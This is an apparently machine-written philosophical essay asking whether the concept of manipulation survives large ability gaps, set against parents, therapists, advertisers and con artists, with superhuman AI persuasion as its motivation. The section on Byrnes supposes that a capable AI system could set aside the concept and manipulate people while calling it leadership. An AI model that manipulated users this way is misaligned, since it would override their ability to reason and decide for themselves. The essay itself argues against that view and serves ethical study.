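# How People Judge Manipulation Between Unequal Parties: Parents, Clinicians, Advertisers and Con Artists

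## The claim that manipulation requires near-equals

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people often consider wrong. Everyday examples include guilt trips, emotional blackmail and advertisements that leave out half the price. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation for its own sake. They discussed it mainly in medical ethics, because a patient's consent seems not to count if a doctor got it by manipulation, and in arguments about advertising and politics. Much of the newer interest comes from worries about software.

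Many of the relationships in which people accuse someone of manipulation are unequal. Parents steer small children, therapists steer clients, companies with research departments sell to tired shoppers, and swindlers telephone pensioners. People call some of this influence care and some of it abuse. A few writers on artificial intelligence doubt that such judgments would still make sense if the difference in ability were very large. They have in mind superhuman AI, meaning an AI system that exceeds every human at understanding, predicting and persuading people. If manipulation makes sense only between parties of roughly equal ability, then telling such a system not to manipulate anyone would be meaningless. Existing unequal relationships offer a way to test that premise.

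### What counts as manipulation

In this section, the persuader is the party who influences and the target is the party who is influenced. Rational persuasion gives the target facts, reasons and evidence to examine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), adds that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny. Coercion is at the opposite extreme from rational persuasion. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines coercion as the threatened or actual use of force, but also allows the word to cover an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. Coercion is usually open, since a threat works only if the target knows about it.

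Many cases fall between the two, and not all of them are manipulation. Someone who wears a good suit to a job interview gives the interviewer very little evidence about what he is usually like, but hardly anyone would say he manipulated her. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening the target's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a definition that experts often use, in which the persuader pursues a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding. A teenager who nags for a new phone may be manipulating a parent under the first definition but not the second, because the parent is fully aware of what is happening and may still give in for no good reason.

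Philosophers disagree about this too. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three rough families. One family holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for instance, define it as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Their account fits a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, knowing that more patients would refuse if they heard that 10% die. It does not easily fit the nagging teenager, whose pressure is obvious.

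Trickery accounts start from deception, which creates a false belief, and extend the idea to other mental states that can go wrong. Noggle's 1996 version describes manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello, who ends up with false beliefs as well as suspicions and rage that his situation doesn't warrant. Peer pressure fits these accounts poorly, because a group can pressure someone to smoke without misleading him about anything.

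Accounts that describe manipulation as pressure are meant to cover cases between unequal parties. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she should take it, but she does because she is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King do not call this coercion, because she could have refused. Most writers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

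Others think the search for a definition is a mistake. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which has typical features but no fixed set of them that is necessary or sufficient. On his view, an act is more manipulative the more it resembles the clearest cases. The typical features include exploiting the target's psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departure from what one would expect in the situation.

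None of these accounts includes a condition on how the abilities of persuader and target compare, and some seem to imply a mismatch. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation, defined it as deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Noggle observes that, on trickery accounts, less intellectually sophisticated people are especially vulnerable to manipulation. The standard definitions do not require the parties to be near-equals, so anyone who thinks manipulation requires this has to argue for it.

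### Three readings of the parity premise

The parity premise is the claim that the concept of manipulation presupposes roughly equal cognitive ability in persuader and target. The closest published statement is in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, by the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. He holds that the better one party can model another, the less sense it makes to ask whether the first is manipulating the second, because the modeler sees the other's choices as the effects of causes. Byrnes writes about modeling people and does not mention equality, so the parity premise is broader than his claim.

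The claim is also ambiguous between three readings, and different evidence would count against each. On the conceptual reading, the word "manipulation" does not apply when the gap between the parties is large, much as "cheating" does not apply where there are no rules. On the reliability reading, the word applies, but people's verdicts about particular cases become too unreliable to use. On the moral reading, the word applies and the verdicts are sound, but the fact that an act is manipulative no longer indicates that it is wrong.

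The conceptual reading is the easiest to refute, because one clear case of manipulation between very unequal parties is enough. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) offers a possible counterexample. An ageing billionaire is writing his will and asks his valet to bring the family photograph albums, so that he can decide how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He will not have time to look through them all. The valet could tilt the decision by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. Armstrong calls this clearly manipulative, and that judgement is hard to dispute. The trick is possible because the valet knows what is in the albums and his employer does not.

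A defender could answer that the billionaire is still a competent adult and that the gap is too small to matter. The reply is fair, so a single case refutes the conceptual reading only for gaps of the same kind and size. People's verdict on the case must also be about manipulation itself. They condemn a con artist partly for lying and partly for stealing, and might condemn him even if they had no concept of manipulation.

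The manipulator can also be the party who knows less. In one of Rudinow's examples, a malingerer who wants a hospital bed pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to a psychiatrist, who sees through the act but has to admit him under the hospital's rules. The psychiatrist understands mental illness far better than the malingerer does, but he still outmaneuvers her. Noggle thinks she was manipulated.

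Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation exploits the target's capacity to act for reasons, which the target must therefore still have. If he is right, nobody can manipulate a newborn, including another newborn with the same capacities. His condition looks a little like a parity requirement, but it sets a minimum capacity for the target and doesn't limit how unequal the target and persuader can be.

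Refuting the reliability reading would take more evidence. Armstrong next supposes that the billionaire is going senile, partly knows it, and wants help to decide as he would have decided in his prime. The billionaire underestimates how far his mind has gone and has a false picture of what he used to be like. This case is harder to judge than the one about the photographs, because it is unclear whether the valet should serve the man as he is now, as he once was, or as he imagines he was. If most cases across large gaps between the parties were like this one, people could keep using the word "manipulation" and get no guidance from it.

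If judgments about very unequal parties are reliable, judges who consider the same cases separately should mostly agree. Some disagreement is to be expected, since philosophers also disagree about the surgeon's survival rates, where the patient may be as clever as the surgeon. Disagreement that grows with the gap between the parties would support the reliability reading. Agreement alone would not show that the judgments are reliable, because judges can share a prejudice. The critic Sarah Skwire made this complaint about two economists who, she thought, saw manipulation wherever poorer people bought things that the economists would not have bought. The verdicts should therefore also follow stable criteria, such as whether the influence serves the target, whether the persuader could admit to it, whether consent or an accepted role permits it, whether it works through considerations that bear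 on the choice, and whether it leaves the target better able to decide alone.

The moral reading says that a large gap between the parties always cancels the presumption against manipulation. This assumes that manipulation is wrong only prima facie, not pro tanto. If it is wrong pro tanto, it always counts against an act, though something weightier may justify the act overall. If it is wrong only prima facie, circumstances can cancel the presumption against it, and then no wrong remains to be outweighed. For example, a striker who feints to get past a defender in a football match has no reason to regret the deception.

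Some familiar cases seem to support the claim. Sunstein thinks that parents do nothing wrong when they tell their children Santa Claus is coming. He also thinks that a doctor might rightly manipulate a patient to protect her from a serious health risk, but this case is weaker support, because the manipulation may still be wrong and only outweighed by its benefit. One way to tell is to ask whether it would have been better to get the same result without manipulation. Noggle asks this about someone who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution not to go back to an abusive partner. The act seems justified, but an honest way of helping her would still have been preferable, so something was wrong with the manipulation.

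A case that is still wrong despite a large gap in ability would count against the moral reading. Suppose an uncle talks his four-year-old niece into swapping her birthday banknote for three shiny coins. The gap is about the same as in the Santa Claus case, yet the swap still looks wrong, which suggests that the gap is not what excuses the parents. Another explanation comes from Patricia Greenspan's view that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and that those terms vary from one relationship to the next.

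A defender of the moral reading might reply that the uncle acts wrongly only by taking the money, and that the manipulation adds nothing to the wrong. Sophie Gibert similarly argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it infringes some other right. The most useful cases therefore keep the loss the same and change only the method.

### Four gaps and six relationships

"A large gap" has been doing a lot of work, and it covers at least four different things.

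A knowledge gap exists when the persuader knows relevant facts that the target does not. Sunstein's example is a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out another $90 in compulsory fees. Disclosure can close this kind of gap, at least if it does not mislead through emphasis. *How much can value learning be disentangled* points out that a persuader can manipulate people with only true statements, by choosing their order.

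A skill gap exists when the persuader is far more practiced at influencing people than the target is at noticing and resisting influence. The gap can remain even when both sides have the same facts. A letting agent has learned from hundreds of viewings how to keep attention on the monthly rent, and a first-time tenant may not think hard about the heating bill even if the figure is on the page.

A capacity gap exists when the target cannot fully understand and weigh the decision. It depends on the target and the decision, not on how brilliant the persuader is. A competent adult who loses to a chess grandmaster does not lack capacity in this sense.

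In a prediction gap, the persuader can predict how the target will respond to each thing the persuader might say. Most people have a little of this ability with those they know well, as a valet does with his employer after years in the house.

*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) uses a partly similar division of the advantages conversational AI agents have over people. Its "strategic asymmetry", the agent's training in sales tactics and human psychology, is a skill gap. Its "familiarity asymmetry" concerns personal data about the target, which matter mainly because they help with prediction. Its third, "intelligence asymmetry", has no exact counterpart among the four. An agent that reasons better than its user may well create gaps in knowledge, skill and prediction, but the user would still be a competent adult.

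The table places six relationships. The entries are rough judgments about a typical pair, and individual pairs will differ a good deal.

| Persuader and target | Knowledge gap | Skill gap | Capacity gap | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and toddler | Very large | Large | Very large, closing with age | Moderate; tantrums still surprise |
| Parent and teenager | Moderate, sometimes reversed | Small, sometimes reversed | Small and closing | Moderate |
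| Therapist and client | Large about treatment, reversed about the client's life | Large | Usually none; may open in a crisis | Moderate |
| Carer and person with dementia | Large about present circumstances | Moderate | Large, uneven and usually widening | Moderate, larger for daily routines |
| Advertiser and buyer | Large about the product | Large | None for most adults | Small for one buyer, larger for the average of many |
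| Con artist and older victim | Very large about the one fact that matters, that the offer is false | Large | Often none | Small to moderate |

The gaps in these relationships differ in kind as well as size, so it would be a mistake to rank them from nearly equal to very unequal and infer a trend. A hotel guest mainly lacks information, so a rule that makes the hotel advertise the full price helps a great deal, but printed information doesn't help a toddler, who lacks the capacity to use it. Old age is not in itself a capacity gap. Many fraud victims understand money well but were deceived by professional con artists.

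Two people can both have far less capacity than those caring for them and still call for different treatment. The toddler has not yet formed settled values, and a parent helps to form them. A person with dementia has held values over a lifetime, so a carer can ask, as the valet did, what that person would have wanted before the dementia.

None of the six has a nearly complete prediction gap. Parents misjudge their children daily, and con artists call people who never pay because they can't predict every reply. Large companies predict better, but mostly in averages. Sunstein recounts a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer themselves. Facebook could influence a population this way, but it was far from knowing what any one user would write next. Byrnes's doubt is about prediction, the one gap that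 no human persuader has come close to making complete.

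## Arguments that a large gap dissolves the concept

Three arguments could support the parity premise. The first extends an idea about blame from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Byrnes makes the second himself. The third builds on how Faden, Beauchamp and King think about a doctor's control over a patient. Strawson was writing about determinism, and Faden, Beauchamp and King about medical consent, so anyone deriving the parity premise from their ideas has to supply some of the steps.

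### People to reason with and people to manage

Strawson wanted to know whether blame makes sense if every action has earlier causes. He approached the question through the feelings people have when others treat them well or badly, such as resentment, gratitude and hurt. Someone who accidentally treads on a person's hand while trying to help may cause as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt, but the injured person will resent the contempt far more. The participant attitude is the outlook in which people react to one another this way.

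Some excuses, such as "He didn't realize", leave that attitude in place because they only show that this particular injury involved no ill will. Others, such as "He's only a child", suggest that resentment is the wrong kind of reaction to him. People then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see him as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". They may still feel pity, fear or some kinds of love, but they can't feel resentment or gratitude. They can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but they can only pretend to reason with him.

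An argument for the parity premise could go like this:

1. To accuse someone of manipulation is to say that he handled a person instead of reasoning with them.
2. Reasoning with someone requires the participant attitude.
3. If the gap in ability is large enough, the abler party can take only the objective attitude to the other.
4. The abler party therefore cannot reason with the other, and can only handle them.
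5. Every influence across such a gap is handling, so the word "manipulation" no longer separates some influences from others.

The weak point is the claim that a large gap leaves only the objective attitude. Strawson admits that his contrast is crude. His example is parents of young children, who cannot hold either attitude in a pure form because a child is not yet capable of full human relationships but is becoming so. Their treatment of the child is a compromise that keeps shifting away from the objective attitude. A father who solemnly thanks his two-year-old for handing over a spoon is partly training her and partly thanking her. In Strawson's account, rehearsals like this gradually become the real thing. If so, the father does not switch from managing his daughter to reasoning with her at any particular age, and there is no threshold at which the word "manipulation" would begin to apply.

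The psychoanalyst is his other mixed case. An analyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient's neurotic behavior and manages the patient instead, so that the suspension will become unnecessary and other people can deal with him as an equal. People can also take the objective attitude toward normal adults for a while, out of curiosity or for relief from the strain of involvement. A woman may spend an evening treating her husband's temper as something to wait out and be quarreling with him again by breakfast, although the difference in their abilities has not changed.

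It is still unclear how far the two attitudes exclude each other. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to work this out more precisely and reported that he had failed. He hoped his failure would prompt Strawson to try, but Strawson did not.

The argument also covers fewer gaps than it seems to. According to Strawson, a person's own incapacity, such as a picture of the world that is pure fantasy, shuts them out of ordinary relationships. Another person's brilliance does not have this effect. A cardiologist can still reason with a patient who knows far less about the heart. At most, the argument applies to gaps in capacity, and it gives no reason to think that gaps in knowledge, skill or prediction would do the same.

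Another problem is that "He's only a child" excuses a child who has hurt someone. In the cases at issue, the child is usually the target, and the adult who influences him has no such excuse. Strawson also describes indignation on behalf of others, which rests on a demand for goodwill towards everyone. A nurse may have to manage a man with severe delusions because arguing with him is useless, but his sister can still be indignant if the nurse manages him into signing over his car.

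The argument holds for some targets. Nobody can reason with a newborn, so there is no contrast between reasoning with a newborn and handling one. Strawson similarly says that civilized people can only try to understand the most severely deranged and control them in the most desirable way. But this follows from how little the target can do, and it would be just as true if the person in charge had very modest ability. Even here, people can ask whose interest the handling serves, and Strawson notes that it may be the handler's, society's or that of the person being handled.

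### Tracing an action back to its source

Byrnes thinks that the everyday concept of manipulation rests on a mistake about free will. His reasoning has five steps:

1. In everyday thought, an action is a person's own if it traces back to that person's free will, which has no cause behind it.
2. Someone else has manipulated the person if the action traces back to that other party's free will instead. If Bob lies about what a button does and a colleague presses it, people feel that the pressing was really Bob's doing.
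3. When people find a cause behind a want, the want seems less the person's own, and the more reliably the cause predicts it, the stronger this impression is. Byrnes says that he might feel a little like a puppet of the hormone that makes him hungry.
4. A mind that models a person well enough will find causes behind everything the person wants, including their deepest desires.
5. For such a mind, no action traces back to the person's uncaused will, so it has no way to separate what the person chose from what somebody else brought about.

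Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks. Nobody who does that wonders whether the rocks are getting a chance to express themselves.

He adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" can name the same act. People are more likely to call an interaction counsel if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. He points out that the famous self-help book is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and that no author would offer readers a guide to manipulating people into liking them. This is a fair observation about how people talk, but approval cannot be the whole difference. In Noggle's example, a friend manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner. Many people would approve of this and still call it manipulation.

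Several readers objected that Byrnes had tied the concept too closely to free will. One offered a definition of deception that doesn't mention free will. It applies to two parties who each have preferences. One says something false or only partly true, which predictably gives the other a false belief, and the other acts on that belief in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This definition doesn't require an uncaused will, so a swindler who lies to his victim still meets it even if he can predict every word the victim will say.

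Another reader made a similar point about the idea of wanting, which control theory can describe as keeping an error signal close to zero. Byrnes replied that a muddled everyday concept can have a similar but well-defined counterpart, and that arguing about whether people really meant the counterpart all along is pointless. He may be right, but he concedes a lot. If people would condemn the same swindlers using the well-defined concept, they can use it in place of the everyday one.

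The definition of deception does not cover every case. It takes the target's preferences as fixed, while Byrnes worries mostly about influence that changes them. He points out that even a plain fact can change what someone wants. A man who hears that his aunt is ill may suddenly want to visit her, but whoever told him has not manipulated him. Another commenter observed that someone can steer people with selected truths that leave their beliefs more accurate than before. Fraud is the easy case for this definition because the victim wants to keep his savings throughout, and only his beliefs are wrong. Small children are a much harder case because their parents help form the preferences one would use to judge the parents' influence.

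The step from prediction to a loss of ownership is also doubtful. Strawson denied that people take the objective attitude to someone because they think his behavior has causes. He says that psychoanalysis restores a patient's freedom by making his behavior intelligible in terms of conscious purposes rather than only unconscious ones. Conscious purposes can have causes too, so ownership depends on the kind of cause. If a man phones his mother every year on her birthday, the call is completely predictable, but nobody thinks it is any less his own. People will think differently if he phones because a hypnotist told him to, even if the hypnotist was never sure it would work. The hunger example seems persuasive mainly because a hormone is not a consideration that anyone weighs, rather than because it predicts a meal well.

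Byrnes could answer that this only describes how people go on thinking, mistakes included. He says much the same when he asks why humans manage to help one another if their idea of manipulation is so confused. His most hopeful answer is that people keep using the faulty picture even when they know better, and that it mostly does no harm. He writes that the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still take a job at NASA and plan routes to it.

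Byrnes still worries that someone who became very good at predicting people might plan with the accurate model and ignore the intuitive picture, which includes the idea of manipulation. Someone planning a route to the moon similarly relies on physics and ignores the impression that the moon follows him home. Byrnes thinks this has already happened among people. He says that those who learn how to change what others want mostly make full use of that skill and tell themselves that they are inspiring or leading. He expects a sufficiently capable AI system to do the same.

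But if a party leader no longer asks whether he is manipulating his followers, the question may still have an answer, and the followers and their families can still ask it. Byrnes's conclusion is about what a concept can do for the mind doing the modeling, particularly whether it would restrain that mind, whereas the parity premise is about whether the concept applies at all. People who are not doing the modeling can still apply it.

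Byrnes also says the picture of free will he describes is partly specific to mainstream Western culture. If the concept of manipulation depended on that picture, we would expect people who do not share it to draw the line between counsel and manipulation somewhere else, or not at all. He admits he does not understand the alternatives well, and he gives no evidence about how people in other cultures judge such cases.

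### When the target cannot resist

In Faden, Beauchamp and King's example of the disapproving doctor, the patient does not find it overwhelmingly difficult to refuse the drug, only awkward and difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Joel Feinberg's spectrum of force, which runs from outright compulsion at one end to simple requests at the other. A measure of this kind invites an argument for the parity premise:

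1. How far an influence controls someone depends on how hard that person finds it to resist.
2. Manipulation controls the target more than rational persuasion does and less than coercion.
3. If the persuader is vastly more able than the target, the target can resist nothing that the persuader says.
4. All of the persuader's influence is then equally controlling, so the measure cannot separate manipulation from persuasion or from coercion.

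This argument is mistaken because an influence can be certain to succeed without exerting any pressure. In accounts of manipulation as pressure, the pressure comes from the unpleasant consequences that a persuader attaches to refusal, such as a doctor's irritation or a friend's sulking. When a railway clerk tells a passenger that her train is leaving from platform 9, not platform 4, she will almost certainly go to platform 9, but the clerk has attached no such consequence to ignoring him. A clerk of superhuman intelligence who said the same thing would put her under no more pressure. A large gap can therefore make a persuader more successful without making refusal any more unpleasant for the target.

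Rudinow's version of the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, counts pressure as manipulative only if the persuader aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. This gives the idea a further defense, because two influences that are equally hard to resist might still differ if one works through the target's fear of being alone and the other through good evidence.

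People could still object to a persuader who could make every threat overwhelming. The medical ethicists Michael Kligman and Charles Culver call an influence coercive when its incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. On their view, such a persuader would be guilty of coercion, which is hardly better than manipulation.

The argument is stronger when the target depends on the persuader for nearly everything. A four-year-old may find his mother's disappointment unbearable. If she sighs when he leaves his carrots and again when he hits his sister, he may be unable to resist either sigh, and both would score the same on a measure of difficulty. Yet making a child feel guilty about hitting someone is different from making him feel guilty about carrots. Noggle thinks it does not seem manipulative to make people feel guilty about something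 clearly immoral. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, agrees that this is usually true, but adds that a person can rub in a deserved rebuke manipulatively. Either way, one has to look at what the guilt is about and how the mother produces it, and a measure of difficulty captures neither.

How hard an influence is to resist is an incomplete measure of manipulation even between equals. Cohen discusses a story by the philosopher Moti Gorin in which James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. James therefore presents him with the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques thinks them over and kills himself. The two may be equally clever, and Jacques's ability to reason is intact. Gorin and Cohen both consider it manipulation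 because of what James was using the arguments for, which a measure of difficulty doesn't capture.

### Operating a person from within

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that no one can define manipulation by separating rational persuasion from other kinds of influence, because they are usually too mixed together. In his view, an influence changes by degrees, along many dimensions at once, until people start to see it as operating a machine, and therefore as manipulation.

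Two examples from Cohen's earlier chapter show what he means. In the first, a stranger asks a grumpy man called Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows it does, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Smith has deceived the stranger, but Cohen does not think he has manipulated him, because Smith did not need to know anything about how the stranger's mind worked. In the second, a beggar watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop. He approaches the father when the man has his hand in his pocket, his children are looking on and the chocolates contrast painfully with the beggar's need. The father gives him money. The beggar has told him nothing false, and the father acts on values he really holds. Cohen counts this as manipulation because the beggar understood his target so well and used that understanding to maneuver him.

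If manipulating someone means operating them like a machine, a large gap between the parties might undermine the concept in the opposite way from Byrnes's argument. A persuader who could predict a person completely would know the effect of every word before saying it, so everything it said might look like operating a machine. If every influence counts as manipulation, the word no longer distinguishes one kind of influence from another.

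Cohen's account has an answer to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, and getting into the target's head is only one of its typical features. A speech therapist may know exactly which picture will get a small boy to attempt the sound "s", but she works openly, the boy enjoys the game, and his parents expected this when they brought him. She has one of the features to a high degree and lacks most of the others. However, the account gives no rule for weighing the features, so it cannot settle a disagreement between an observer who sees a machine being operated and one who sees a skilled professional at work. Cohen accepts part of this criticism, since he argues that people need a practical grasp of manipulation before any definition is useful to them.

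Cohen applies the word "manipulation" freely to unequal relationships. In his view, a parent manipulates a small daughter by getting her out of her pajamas with the claim that dressing quickly will prove she is "truly a grown up." A psychoanalyst likewise manipulates a patient by encouraging her to transfer to him the love she once felt for a parent, to bring out what she is hiding. If Cohen is right about these cases, the concept still applies when the parties differ in ability.

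Cohen does not think that such acts must be wrong, either. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) rejects the claim that treating people as if they were machines is necessarily disrespectful. In a later paper, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is not inherently bad, partly because it helps people cooperate where rational persuasion would fail. This argument applies equally between friends and colleagues, where there is no gap, so it gives defenders of the parity premise no special reason to say that manipulation across a large gap is not wrong.

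### Predicting and steering

A useful test of these arguments is a case where one person can predict another perfectly, but only in one situation. Suppose a mother knows with certainty that when it is time to leave the playground, her two-year-old will come at once if someone mentions the ducks on the way home, and will scream otherwise.

In one version, the boy's grandfather mentions the ducks. The mother knows what will follow but does nothing to bring it about, so nobody could accuse her of manipulating her son. In another, she mentions the ducks herself, and they do walk past them. In a third, she mentions the ducks although she knows the council drained the pond last week. In the last version, the ducks are there, but she mentions them to make him forget the bag of sweets on the bench, which she wants to eat herself.

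The mother predicts her son equally well in all four versions. Most people would probably say she tricked him over the drained pond and the sweets, and many would not object to the honest mention of the ducks. Prediction alone therefore does not make her act manipulative. How she uses it and what she is trying to achieve also matter.

The four accounts handle these versions with varying success. Strawson's mixed attitude fits the honest version, since the mother is partly managing the boy and partly giving him a reason that a two-year-old can appreciate. Byrnes's argument implies that the question should become less coherent for her as her predictions improve, yet she can tell a full pond from an empty one just as easily as before. The definition of deception covers the empty pond but may not cover the sweets, because there she tells her son nothing false. A measure of how hard the words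 are to resist cannot distinguish the versions if words that are sure to work count as irresistible. Such words should not count as irresistible, since a father can be certain that his daughter will refuse mushrooms without thinking she is unable to eat them.

The remaining disagreement is about the honest version. Cohen would probably call it manipulation, since it closely resembles his pajamas example. Gorin's definition, as Cohen reports it, would also count it as manipulation if the mother wants to leave because lunch is ready and offers the ducks only because they will get her son to go, since her reason for leaving would then have nothing to do with the one she gives him. People who find this too strict can point out that he does get to see the ducks.

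Both ways of judging the case depend on steering, which means choosing what to say because of the response you expect. Prediction makes steering more effective, but people can steer without predicting well. A fraudster who sends the same fake parcel notice to a million phones can't predict how any particular person will respond, but he is still trying to manipulate everyone who opens it.

It is less obvious that someone can predict other people well without steering them. The mother knows that the ducks will bring her son along and that silence will bring a scream, so she picks the result whatever she does. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, make a similar point about doctors, who have to put either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He is bound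 to bump into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. This answer works because the man can also bump into people by accident. Someone who foresaw every effect of every movement would never do so by accident, and would need a different excuse.

The mother's reason for choosing her words might excuse her. Suppose she always tells her son what will happen next, whether or not it makes him easier to deal with, and today the next thing is ducks. She foresees that he will come along, but that is not why she tells him. Byrnes considers a similar idea, imagining an adviser with no stake in what the other person ends up wanting. He grants that the idea fits common intuitions well, but he rejects it because nobody can explain a difficult subject without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices confusion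 and tries again, which steers what the listener believes, and beliefs are closely connected to wants.

He is right that a teacher cannot be indifferent to everything in the pupil's head, but she can try to change one thing and leave another alone. A woman who explains compound interest to her brother can want him to understand what a loan will cost without minding whether he borrows. If she foresees that understanding the cost will put him off, an observer cannot tell from this one conversation whether she was aiming at his understanding or his decision. It would help to know whether she would have explained it just as carefully if she had expected the explanation to encourage him. With a mother and her toddler, a friend who visits often might find out in a few weeks by noticing whether the mother also mentions the ducks on days when she would rather stay.

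## Five principles tried on matched cases

The friend who watches the mother at the playground is testing the idea that a persuader should care whether the target sees the point. Other observers might ask whether the boy ends up better off, or whether his mother could tell him what she is doing. Philosophers have turned such questions into at least five principles for judging influence. If people judge manipulation by such principles, only a principle that depends on the two parties' relative abilities supports the parity premise.

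### One story, four tellers

The principles are easier to compare if the words stay the same and only the speaker changes. Suppose this story is true. A six-year-old boy chased a ball into the road, and a van driver who was reading a message on his phone hit and killed him. The claim against the driver exceeded his insurance coverage, and the driver's family lost their house.

A mother tells this story to her four-year-old at the kerb because he has started pulling his hand out of hers, and she stops before the part about the house. A therapist tells it to a client who reads messages while driving and has asked her to help him stop. An insurance company tells it in a television advertisement for extra liability cover. A con artist tells it to a widow who still drives, in her kitchen, and then sells her a policy that does not exist. All four want to frighten the listener, and none of them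 lies about the boy.

### Who gains

Under the interest principle, influence is acceptable if it serves the target and objectionable if it serves the persuader at the target's expense. A persuader can benefit without the influence being objectionable, as when a shopkeeper who hopes to profit truthfully says that a coat is warm. Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a version of the principle. She says a manipulator makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them "in ways typically not in her self-interest". The principle easily separates the mother, who is keeping her son alive, from the con artist, who is taking the widow's savings.

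It has more trouble with cases where someone manipulates another person for that person's own good. Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* describes a woman with dementia who seems to have an infection. Her son explains why she should go to hospital, but she refuses. She would go if her husband told her to. He died years ago, but she often mistakes her son for him. The son waits until she calls him by his father's name, then pretends to be his father and asks her to get treatment, and she agrees.

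Gorin thinks the son clearly manipulated her, although he meant no harm and probably did none. Many people would say he did the right thing and still feel uneasy about how he did it. The interest principle can't explain that unease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that people who agree that a nudge benefits its targets can still disagree about whether it is wrongfully manipulative.

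### Whether the persuader could admit it

The test under the disclosure principle is whether the persuader could reveal the method and aim without defeating the influence or causing justified resentment. This resembles Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but their test is whether the target actually noticed. A patient under anaesthetic notices nothing the nurse does during an operation, yet the nurse could describe all of it beforehand without causing either problem.

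Because of this difference, the principle avoids an objection that the philosopher Michael Klenk makes to the hidden-influence account in *(Online) Manipulation*. A car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by telling the buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in it. If the buyer sees through this appeal to his pride, the account implies that no manipulation took place. Klenk finds that odd, because the salesman did the same thing either way. He adds that, on this account, victims seem to be at fault for not being alert enough to prevent their own manipulation. Under the disclosure principle, the verdict is the same whether or not the buyer catches on, because the salesman could hardly announce that he was playing on the buyer's vanity.

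A case from Gorin is harder to handle. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. After a bad week she starts drinking again, her work suffers and he gets the job.

A defender of the disclosure principle can condemn him only by appealing to its clause about justified resentment. Her resentment is justified because he used her addiction against her for his own gain. But to explain this, the defender has to mention her interests or her weakness, which belong to other principles.

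### Whether anyone permitted it

According to the authority principle, influence is acceptable if it stays within the limits of what the target has consented to or what an accepted role permits. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), the ethicist Hugh Breakey argues that people should influence one another only with consent, or in ways they would expect the other person to consent to. Expectations therefore matter a great deal. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct, so a lawyer who doesn't mention it is not manipulating them. People also expect salespeople and politicians to argue for one side, though not to lie.

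In the story, the therapist's client has asked for help, and the mother is doing something nearly everyone thinks parents should do. The widow also agreed to listen, but to an insurance agent.

But an accepted role can itself create pressure. Faden, Beauchamp and King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, write that the patient who takes a drug to please her doctor is under "a heavy measure of control by the physician's role". The position that entitles him to recommend the drug also makes his displeasure hard to bear. A defender of the principle could reply that a doctor's role permits advice but not sulking. That is probably right, but the principle doesn't help us decide what else the role permits.

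Roles can also overlap. Breakey mentions someone who needs a car and has a best friend who sells cars. The buyer may assume that the friendship comes first and that his friend will tell him about every fault, while the friend may think ordinary sales talk is fine.

### Whether it shows the target a reason

Under the reasons principle, influence is acceptable when it works through considerations that bear on the choice, and objectionable when it exploits a weakness. Gorin (2018), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". He contrasts this with honest argument. Someone honestly trying to persuade a friend will normally stop if she notices that her argument is unsound, even if he is nodding along, because she wants him to be convinced for good reasons. A manipulator who notices the same flaw has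 no reason to stop, because the argument is working.

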